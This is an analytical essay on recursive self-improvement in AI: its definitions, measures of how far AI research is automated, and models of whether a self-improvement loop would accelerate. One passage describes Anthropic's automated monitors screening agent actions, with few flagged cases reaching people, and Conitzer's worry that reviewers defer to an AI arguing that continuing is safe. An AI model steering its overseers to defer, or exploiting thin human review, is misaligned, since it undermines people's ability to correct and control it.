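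The proof that a self-description is necessary rests on strong assumptions. It treats each change as the program writing out its complete successor, so the program must be able to reproduce all of its code. Ordinary software can change part of its code without rewriting the rest. An agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, can replace one line in a file. The proof also excludes systems that get their code from outside, although a program on a normal computer can read its own files. The researchers accept that such systems can modify themselves, but regard them as dependent on external support.

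Experiments have given conflicting results on whether language models have special access to their own workings. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang cite work by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. Song, Hu and Mahowald found no such advantage in 21 models when they asked about grammar. A model's weights are also far too large for it to read at once, and Gödel Agent rewrites the code around its model but not the model itself.

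These are good reasons to doubt that today's models fully understand themselves, but weaker reasons to think that this lack of understanding limits their improvement. AlphaZero learned to beat the best chess program without any description of its own code, though it never changed its update rule. A self-description might matter more to a system that redesigns its own method of learning. To test that, researchers would have to give otherwise identical systems different amounts of access to their own code and compare how much each one improved.

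## Whether it counts while people still take part

For the self-modifying programs described so far, people chose the benchmarks and paid for the computing. People do much more when an AI laboratory uses its current model to help build the next one: they pick the projects, review the code and decide what to release. Some authors already call this use of a model recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for systems that can do all the work themselves.

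### How much help each definition allows

The loosest definitions put no limit on human help. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), for example, describes recursive self-improvement as "when AI systems help train their successors". By that standard, it had begun by July 2025, when a research centre at Georgetown University held a workshop on the subject. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports from the workshop that developers were using language models on a massive scale to filter training data and grade solutions. One employee of a leading laboratory had used AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models.

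Other authors allow only a little human help. Shirin Ghaffary's Bloomberg article *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the idea as AI improving itself with "little to no help from humans". Favaro and Clark's definition is stricter still and requires full autonomy. They say in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that no system meets it yet.

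Even the strict definitions differ on whether they describe what a system can do or what a laboratory lets it do. As Cunningham quotes him, Clark means a system that "could plausibly" build its own successor, though he has also used the phrase "no-human-involved AI R&D", which sounds like a description of how a laboratory works. Toner and colleagues define full automation by practice, as AI systems driving the entire research process. If a model could build its successor alone but the laboratory's managers insisted on choosing the training data, the model would meet Clark's definition, but the laboratory would not have reached full automation as Toner and colleagues define it.

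A system can also work alone without improving on itself. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes asking an ordinary commercial AI system to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. Conitzer's one short prompt gave little detail on how to proceed, and the system did the rest. When he asked it to improve the new model, it tried many changes, apparently with some success. The new model was still far less capable than the system that built it, which didn't surprise Conitzer, given how little computing power was available.

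The definitions also differ over which work has to be automatic. Toner and colleagues count designing and manufacturing better hardware as part of AI research and development. Eth and Davidson ask only whether AI could substitute for any *remote* research worker at a leading company. If a technician still had to install processors, AI research and development would not be fully automated on a literal reading of Toner and colleagues, but it could still meet Eth and Davidson's test. In Favaro and Clark's sketch of full recursive self-improvement, people still oversee and check a growing "virtual lab" that AI systems run.

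### Removing the people, or removing the machines

Ajeya Cotra, who writes forecasts about AI, gives a way to measure how much people still matter. In April 2026 she published *Six Milestones for AI Automation* on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. It starts from a thought experiment in which all the people in a sector suddenly stop working, and the machines have to carry on without them. She names three points along the way:

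- **Adequacy** is the first point at which removing the people cuts output by less than 100%. The machines can make some progress alone, however slowly.
- **Parity** is the first point at which removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy** is the first point at which removing the people would make the sector more productive.

Farming hasn't reached adequacy. Removing tractors and other machines would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but removing people would cut them by 100%, because tractors don't farm on their own. Chess has passed supremacy. A person can still team up with a chess program, but would only slow it down.

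The two losses in the farming example add up to more than 190% because some of the output counts towards both. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year with its staff and AI agents working together. The staff alone would make 40 units, and the agents alone would get stuck and make none. Removing the agents would therefore reduce progress by 60%, and removing the staff would reduce it by 100%, for a total of 160%. Sixty of the units need both staff and agents, so they are included in both losses.

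The total can also be less than 100%. If staff and agents mostly competed for the same processors, each group might make 80 units alone, and removing either would reduce output by only 20%.

The table follows the laboratory through Cotra's milestones with invented figures. Progress with both staff and agents counts as 100 in every row.

| Stage | Progress without AI | Progress without people | Loss from removing AI | Loss from removing people |
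|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Adequacy | 35 | 2 | 65% | 98% |
| Parity | 25 | 30 | 75% | 70% |
| "Full automation", in Cotra's earlier sense | 10 | 80 | 90% | 20% |
| Supremacy | 5 | 110 | 95% | None; progress rises by 10% |

The fourth row uses a definition from Cotra's earlier predictions, in which AI research counts as fully automated if firing all of the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%. She calls that threshold arbitrary. Under this definition, people could still contribute usefully in a "fully automated" laboratory.

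The milestones also show that "no humans needed" is ambiguous. At adequacy, the machines can make some progress without people, but much more slowly than at present. A system at that stage might satisfy Favaro and Clark's definition by building a slightly better successor over several years, but no competitive laboratory would want to rely on it. At supremacy, the machines can keep up the present pace without people.

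In April 2026, Cotra thought that AI research probably hadn't reached adequacy. She expected that giant teams of agents working without people would get catastrophically stuck within weeks, but she wouldn't have been totally shocked to learn that adequacy had already been reached. Her best guess was that it would come within a couple of years, with parity perhaps two years later and supremacy within another year. Adequacy will be hard to observe because nobody would hand a laboratory over to agents that could barely run it.

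AI can also considerably speed up research at a laboratory that hasn't passed any of these milestones. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR similarly thought that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial speed-up before full automation. Anyone who waits for full autonomy before worrying could therefore start too late.

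### People who supply chips or approve steps

In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an AI safety event that tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement. Its members soon found they had to be clearer about what they meant by the term. Conitzer describes several cases. In one, people still have to do some steps, but AI does others and makes the whole process much faster. This already seems true to him. In another, AI does everything except that people keep supplying hardware. In a third, people only approve the steps that the AI proposes.

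The hardware case is probably the easiest to settle. A system that designs its successor alone is the sole designer even if people supply the processors, just as a novelist is the sole author of a book printed on a mill's paper. Cotra applies her milestones separately to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. Research could reach supremacy while production still depended completely on people. That dependence would matter for control, since people could stop supplying processors, but it wouldn't make the design work less autonomous.

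Approval is harder to classify because reviewers can be involved to very different degrees. A reviewer who understands each proposal and rejects the bad ones is taking part in the research. Conitzer worries about reviewers who no longer understand what is going on but let the process continue because the AI argues that doing so is safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who sees that an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to overrule a system that knows more than they do.

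Cotra's test is of limited help here because it measures productivity. Suppose agents make 80 changes a week when people approve each one, and could make 100 without waiting for approval. Removing the reviewers would raise output by a quarter, which looks like supremacy. But without reviewers to stop it, one change that corrupted the training data might ruin a whole training run. Measuring the reviewers' contribution requires counting the failures they prevent, which may be rare.

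A more direct test is how often the approval changes the outcome, and whether the reviewers are right when it does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (September 2026) reports figures released by Anthropic on who does the checking. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor screened every action before it took effect and blocked more than 21,000 out of over a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people saw around 50 of those.

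People at Anthropic therefore can't be approving most individual steps. They set up the monitors, look at the most worrying cases and review some of the finished work. This could be a sensible use of their time if the monitors pick cases well, but it means the phrase "with human oversight" covers an arrangement in which software makes nearly all the decisions about what to allow.

### Writing code

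Toner and colleagues rank the tasks of AI research roughly from easiest to hardest to automate: engineering, running experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. The evidence for automation is much stronger toward the easier end.

In May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include experimental code and short scripts. The 80% figure may understate Claude's share a little, because Anthropic can't trace every line and some of the remaining code comes from other automatic tools.

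AI can write a large share of the code without contributing a large share of the progress. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Favaro and Clark say this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. When Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's newest model as without AI. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure was somewhat lower. METR also doubts staff surveys, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers.

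In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Such work probably wouldn't have happened without AI, so it adds to what the laboratory can do without replacing anyone.

Code review is also becoming partly automated. A version of Claude now reads proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested it on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its public website. The company says human review has become a bottleneck as agents produce more code.

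### Running experiments

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, built a small system called autoresearch that runs experiments without supervision. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and checks whether the result improved. It keeps or discards the change and then tries another (Karpathy, 2026). People don't edit the training code, but they write the plain text file that tells the agent how to do its research.

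Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent tried about 700 changes over two days and found 20 that helped. Karpathy applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which then trained 11% faster. This suggests that at least some of the improvements were not specific to the small model, although the larger one was still small by the standards of commercial laboratories.

Critics replied that developers had been doing this for years with AutoML, software that automatically searches for better model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because his agent can write any code, learn from its earlier experiments and look things up online. Much of AutoML relies on random variation or evolutionary search, which doesn't improve when language models do. A better language model could make autoresearch better at experimenting, so its results could in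 principle feed back into the search and make the process recursive.

People did not take part in Karpathy's experiment, but the agent was tuning a different, much smaller model, so nothing it found improved the agent itself. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to close that gap by having swarms of agents tune small models and then testing the best ideas at larger and larger scales, with people contributing "optionally" at the edges. He concedes that this will be much more complex than his experiment, which had only 630 lines of training code.

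Anthropic runs a similar test on each of its new models. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

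The comparison between models is more useful than the figure of 52, because how much faster the code can get depends on how inefficient it was to begin with. Favaro and Clark also warn against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. People chose the code, the goal and the checks, but within those limits Claude went from slightly below a skilled researcher's result to far above it in less than a year.

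### Coming up with ideas

Anthropic has also given agents a more open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the experiment, the lowest expected score is the weak supervisor's own, and the highest is the strong model's after training on correct answers. The agents try to recover as much of the gap as possible without training the strong model on those answers.

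Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap between the weak model and the strong one in roughly a week, while the agents recovered 97%. If the weak model scored 60 and the strong one could reach 80, the researchers' method would score 64.6 and the agents' 79.4. The agents proposed their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another. In total, they used about 800 hours and $18,000 of computing.

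The result has important limits. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents didn't have to define success. The agents also spent ten times as many hours on the problem as the two researchers, assuming each researcher worked a 40-hour week. And the method didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic deploys, where supervision matters most.

A different test covers smaller decisions. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher took what turned out to be a detour. They showed models the work up to each moment and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

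These were all moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The overall result therefore depends on how often researchers choose badly. If they did so one time in five, a model with these two scores would win about 29% of all comparisons. Researchers would have to choose badly about two thirds of the time for it to win half. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence that the models improved, but it doesn't show that Claude makes better research decisions than Anthropic's staff.

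### Claude "leads" and OpenAI's "intern"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of AI involvement in its research as a whole. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads" in the scale's wording, it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

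Claude led 26% of the measured work in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, so people were still closely directing at least 64% of it. None was at AL5, which would require a system to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with nobody involved. Claude's share rose very quickly, from less than 1% in February according to Mint, or from 1% in March according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

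The name of the level illustrates McDermott's complaint. In ordinary English, whoever leads a research project decides what it is for, but on this scale the person who writes the prompt decides that, and Claude "leads" as an experienced employee might take charge of an assignment. If the company had said that Claude carries out 26% of the work from brief instructions, fewer readers would think that Claude runs a quarter of the laboratory.

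That same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached a goal with a more modest name, an "automated research intern", in *Research acceleration*, a post about how its staff use coding agents. It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities. OpenAI's next target, as Toner and colleagues note, is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

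Both companies measured themselves, as did most of the sources of the figures above. The table shows who did the scoring in each case and what people still contributed.

| Evidence | Who or what did the scoring | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's autoresearch | A computer measured the training results; Karpathy reported them | The training code, the measure and the instructions |
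| More than 80% of merged code | Anthropic's own records | Goals, direction and review |
| Training code 52 times as fast | Fixed checks and a timer, in Anthropic's own test | The code, the goal and the checks |
| 97% of the supervision gap | A rubric that Anthropic's researchers wrote | The problem and the rubric |
| 64% of next-step comparisons | Claude | The research session up to that point |
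| Claude "leads" 26% of research | Anthropic's own models, from Slack messages and other internal records | The high-level prompt and supervision |
| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI's own measurements | Priorities, well-defined tasks and direction |

Self-reported figures aren't necessarily wrong, and timed results are hard to bias. Anthropic also published several results that weaken its case, such as the 20% in the second next-step test. Using Claude to judge Claude is more of a concern. A model may rate suggestions more highly when they resemble its own, and newer models may resemble the judge more closely than older ones do. Scores could therefore rise even if the suggestions were no better. Having outside researchers judge a sample of the same cases would show how large this effect is.

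### Whether choosing the problem is the decisive part

People still make most of the decisions about which problems are worth solving, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Researchers often call this taste or judgement. If it is the part of research that matters most, automating everything else produces a very good assistant and leaves people in charge of progress. Favaro and Clark accept that this is a natural objection to their evidence and give three replies.

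They argue first that AI rarely advances through great ideas. Important new designs, such as the Transformer behind most current language models, arrive years apart. In between, most researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude does this kind of work well. Conitzer adds that people sometimes find a good idea just by trying many things. Autoresearch found 20 useful changes this way, with a success rate below 3%.

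That approach requires experiments that use little computing power. Suppose a laboratory has 100 ideas to test at full scale, five of which would work, and enough computing power to test ten. If it picks ten at random, it will find 0.5 working ideas on average. If its researchers' picks work 30% of the time, it will find three. Finding three by random picking would take six times as much computing power. Agents that write the experimental code for free wouldn't help, because computing power limits the number of tests.

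Karpathy's answer would be to test ideas on small models first. That works when an idea's effect carries over to larger models, as the effects of his 20 changes did to some extent. But the supervision method that recovered 97% of the gap in a small experiment didn't carry over cleanly. Somebody had to notice this and care about it, because the agents had already done what the rubric rewarded. This suggests that judging results remains important even after agents can generate ideas.

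Favaro and Clark next argue that AI doesn't need taste to matter. If people only set direction, which is a few percent of the work, and Claude does the rest, each person can steer far more research than before. This seems right, and it supports the prosaic definition of recursive self-improvement, but not their own, which requires the system to build its successor without anyone steering.

Directing research may also become harder as there is more of it to direct. Anthropic's staff now produce more new ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue. When projects take less effort to carry out, choosing well between them becomes more valuable, so people could spend fewer hours on the work even as their contribution becomes more important. Toner and colleagues describe a stronger version of this possibility, which they call the expanding pie. Each time AI takes over one kind of task,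 researchers find that further progress requires a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. Research might then go very fast while people remain central to it.

The last reply is that taste may be one more skill that AI systems lack for a time and then acquire. Favaro and Clark point out that models used to be bad at explaining jokes and later became good at it. The next-step results are weak evidence for this view, for the reasons given above. But Favaro and Clark also admit that it is unclear whether today's training methods can produce this kind of judgement.

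AI could take longer to acquire research judgement than other skills, because models improve fastest where an evaluator can score their answers quickly and reliably, as the earlier results from mathematics and programming show. A choice of research direction may take years to prove right or wrong, and nobody sees what would have happened with a different choice. Toner and colleagues mention a similar view among sceptics, who think the tasks AI is automating now are unusually easy to describe and assess. If so, fast progress on those tasks is weak evidence of fast progress on the rest. But people learn research judgement from the same slow and noisy feedback, so it must be possible to learn something from it.

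The experts at the workshop couldn't agree on a result that would settle the matter in advance. Some researchers see permanent bottlenecks in tasks that others expect AI to learn next. When Toner and colleagues wrote their report, they knew of no benchmarks for coming up with ideas or for strategy, and they warned that evidence of progress on those tasks might not appear until shortly before full automation.

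Laboratories could measure some relevant things now. One is how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. Computing power is expensive and scarce, so this ratio would show how far a company trusts its models' judgement when a bad choice would waste it. Another is whether researchers who hand over a task to AI keep finding new ones that only they can do. If they stopped finding such tasks and progress continued at the same pace, it would be hard to argue that their judgement was still the decisive part.

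## Whether a self-improvement loop must accelerate

Progress in a laboratory that ran without people might still slow every year if each new model were harder to improve than the last, and not enough better at research to make up for it. I. J. Good, by contrast, wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion once a machine could design better machines.

### From better designers to an explosion

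In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turns Good's remark into an argument with numbered premises. He uses "AI+" to mean a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" to mean one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
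4. So there will be AI++.

Each line includes the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters and decisions to stop. Chalmers supports line 1 by arguing that the brain is a machine people should eventually be able to copy, and that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight. Line 2 assumes that engineers can improve a method that works. A better learning algorithm should produce a more capable AI, but a more exact copy of a brain wouldn't be cleverer than the brain.

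Line 3 uses Good's reasoning. Suppose the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than whoever built it. If it is also 10% better at design, it can build a successor 10% more intelligent than itself. The successor can do the same, and after 49 rounds the latest system is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first.

The argument works only if extra intelligence brings at least as much extra ability to design. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the argument's most crucial assumption. He lists three ways it could fail: intelligence might have a ceiling, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish. In his example of diminishing returns, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are.

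Even if the thesis is true, progress needn't accelerate. If each of the 49 rounds takes a year, intelligence grows by 10% a year for 49 years. For the growth rate to rise, the rounds have to get shorter or the gains larger. If each round instead takes 10% less time than the one before, all 49 take just under ten years.

Chalmers distinguishes the "speed explosion", in which each round is shorter than the last, from the intelligence explosion. He quotes a 1996 version by Yudkowsky, in which AI systems design computer chips and the chips double the designers' speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the infinite series is over in four years. Chalmers points out that either explosion could happen without the other. By "soon after" in his own argument, he means only "within decades", so his conclusion could be true of a loop that never accelerated.

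### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. Exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years. Most defenders of the hypothesis therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity in a finite time. In Nick Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

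Thorstad thinks claims that self-improvement will accelerate need very strong evidence, because fast growth usually doesn't last. A 1960 paper fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion.

His main evidence is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. The productivity of chip research also fell, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law, the regular doubling of what computer chips can do, continued over that period only because companies spent enormously more on research.

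He also doubts that better hardware brings equal gains in intelligence. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper says that the best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Computers clearly haven't become 33 million times as intelligent. On problems such as chess, Go and weather forecasting, exponential growth in hardware has produced only linear gains in performance.

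The chip example can also support the other side. Moore's law continued because research effort grew about as fast as the research got harder. In a self-improvement loop, the AI being improved supplies the research effort. Suppose each doubling of its research ability takes 1.5 times as much work as the previous one. After a doubling, the AI does twice as much work in a month, so the next doubling takes three quarters as long. If each doubling took three times as much work as the previous one, the next would take one and a half times as long. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

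The hardware objection depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess strength is normally measured in Elo points, and every extra 100 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.8, so a steady gain in points is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers concedes that his own argument can likewise succeed on one measure of intelligence and fail on a rescaled one. A claim about acceleration needs a scale tied to something that matters, such as how much research a system can do.

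Thorstad's case is strongest against growth that continues until machines are thousands of times as intelligent as people. He treats weaker economic claims separately, calling them contentious but worth serious consideration. A loop that accelerated for three years and then stalled would not be a singularity in his sense but could still change the world a great deal.

### A model of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues study this weaker possibility, self-sustaining acceleration. Their basic model has three main quantities. Algorithmic efficiency, A, rises as the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls, so a method that needs half as much doubles A. Capability, C, is how good the resulting models are. The third quantity, Ȧ, is the rate at which researchers and AI systems find improvements. The number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed.

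Greater efficiency raises capability, and more capable models find improvements faster. There is also a direct effect of A on Ȧ, because earlier discoveries can make later ones easier or harder to find. The strength of each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%. Multiplying the elasticities around the loop and adding the direct effect gives the total:

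$$E = \varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}$$

If E is more than 1, a 1% rise in A raises the rate of discovery by more than 1%, so A's percentage growth rate rises. If E is less than 1, that growth rate falls. If E is exactly 1, it stays constant, and A grows exponentially.

Suppose the direct elasticity is 0.3, a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%, and a 1% rise in efficiency raises capability by 0.8%. The total, E, is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2 to the power of E − 1, or about 0.81, a fall of 19%. If a 1% rise in capability sped up discovery by 1% instead of 0.5%, E would be 1.1 and each doubling would raise the growth rate by about 7%.

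| Total elasticity | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Falls by 19% | About 30 years |
| 1.0 | None | 10 years |
| 1.1 | Rises by 7% | About 7½ years |

Taken literally, the last row reaches infinity after about 15 years. This is physically impossible, so the elasticities would have to fall at some point.

The proportionality thesis is neither necessary nor sufficient for acceleration in this model. If the direct elasticity is 0.5 and the two links in the loop are 0.8 each, the total is 1.14, even though both links give less than proportionate returns. If earlier discoveries make later ones much harder, the direct elasticity could be −0.5, and two fully proportionate links would then bring the total to only 0.5.

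Thorstad's evidence about drugs and chips concerns the direct elasticity. Economists find that it is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, and studies of software and AI algorithms also find it too low to sustain acceleration alone. How much the loop through capability adds is still unknown. Good overlooked this when he wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, since the total elasticity could be below 1 even if machines did all the design work.

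Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently derives a similar threshold using a quantity like the reproduction number in epidemiology, which is the number of people each patient infects. An improvement "reproduces" if it speeds up later research by more than the research has become harder. Laboratories can also pass improvements to one another. If each of two laboratories gets back 0.7 of an improvement through its own loop and 0.4 through the other's, neither could sustain the process alone, but together they reach 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

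### Estimating the strength of the loop

To estimate whether AI research has crossed the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experiments and AI agents into one quantity, research effort (R). The condition then becomes a product of three terms:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\dot{A},R}}{1-\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A}} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term is the return to research. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The paper takes both to be tripling every year, which gives a return of 1.

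The last term is how much capability rises with efficiency. The researchers measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They don't observe the effect of efficiency directly, so they assume that a more efficient method works like extra training compute. In Epoch AI's data, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 is associated with a rise of roughly 6.5 points on the index.

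The middle term is how much research productivity rises when a model scores one point higher. With the other two terms at 1 and 6.5, acceleration would sustain itself only if this term were more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research more than about 15% more productive.

The paper estimates the actual figure at about 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). An average of 15% would have required a more than ninefold gain.

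The fourfold figure is a staff estimate with the weaknesses already described, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also covers only people, who are one input to research, and concerns a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* summarises Thomas Kwa's argument, based on how much code Anthropic's staff merge, that their individual gain is above twofold. A twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

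The threshold is uncertain too. Other estimates in the paper put the growth of algorithmic efficiency as high as tenfold a year. With that figure and the rest unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year without a matching rise in discoveries, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

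An average over 16 points can also hide a change in how much each point adds. If the first eight points had added 1% each, the last eight would have had to add about 18% each, which is above the threshold, to reach a fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say that the link from capability to algorithmic progress is the most uncertain part of the model.

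Better measurements are hard to get. In an earlier METR experiment, using data from early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower (METR, 2026). METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who expect to gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so METR considers the new results unreliable and thinks they understate the benefit.

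### Bottlenecks

An elasticity that is above the threshold now could fall later if another input runs short. Cunningham and colleagues consider shortages of human labour, data, and computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers.

Experiments use a lot of computing power. By one estimate that the paper cites, about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. Extra ideas are of little use without the computing power to test them. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

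A shortage of training compute could matter because some methods help only in large training runs. The paper describes an extreme version in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency above the amount of compute adds nothing. With 10 units of compute, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, and raising it further to 20 leaves capability at 100. A reasonable reply is that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because laboratories kept building larger computers. If computing power stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that help in small runs.

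Data could impose a similar limit. Some of what researchers count as better algorithms is better data, and filtering a body of text properly is mostly a one-time gain. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are more promising, since AI systems can help build them.

The agents may run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and other colleagues measured this on nanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Agents found speed-ups cheaply at first, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought little further gain. Human contributors cost more at first, an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, but their returns diminished much more slowly.

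AI may also improve only some parts of the training process. Suppose training has two stages that each use 50 units of compute, and agents can improve only the second. Making the second stage ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total to just over 50. Overall efficiency can never more than double, because the first stage still uses 50 units. Progress could look explosive while the second stage was improving and then stop, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt".

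The time it takes to develop a new AI model can limit the loop even when nothing else does. In Burtsev's model, an improvement has to be built into a new AI model before it can help with research, and a laboratory can't make this process arbitrarily fast by doing more research in the meantime. If each improvement leads to another 1.5 times as large after a six-month development cycle, improvements can grow by at most 50% every six months.

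Acceleration could also be limited to the capabilities that help improve algorithms, since the loop needs only those. A model might become very good at making training code faster without getting better at running a hospital. Chalmers similarly argues that an explosion in programming ability would spread only to abilities that depend on it, and he thinks it is more likely to spread to scientific ability than to happiness.

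### Large gains without self-sustaining acceleration

A loop below the threshold could still produce a large speed-up. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, of which 80 are coding and analysis and 20 are waiting for experiments. If AI makes the coding and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 28 hours. If AI reduces that work to almost nothing, the project takes about 20 hours, making it about five times as fast.

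That gain can happen only once, because none of the 80 hours remain, but its effect can last a long time. In the earlier example with a total elasticity of 0.7, suppose the first doubling of A takes a year without automation. Each later doubling takes longer than the one before, so eight doublings take more than 18 years. If automation makes research five times as fast from the start, they take less than four years. By then A has grown 256-fold, and its growth rate is only slightly lower than the initial rate without automation.

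People living through those four years would see very rapid change, even though the growth rate would be falling throughout. So a slowdown after automation would be some comfort to anyone worried about an infinite explosion, but it would do little to reassure people who had to adapt to the first few years.

### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks friction will keep AI from reaching the point where self-improvement accelerates. His article *Lossy self-improvement* lists three requirements for recursive self-improvement: models keep producing better models, each gain leads to a bigger one, and the loop doesn't lose efficiency as it runs. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but he expects the loop to lose too much efficiency for progress to take off.

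One loss arises because agents can optimise only narrow targets. A system like Karpathy's autoresearch is good at lowering a single measure of error, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together. In his experience, most of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last few percent of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else.

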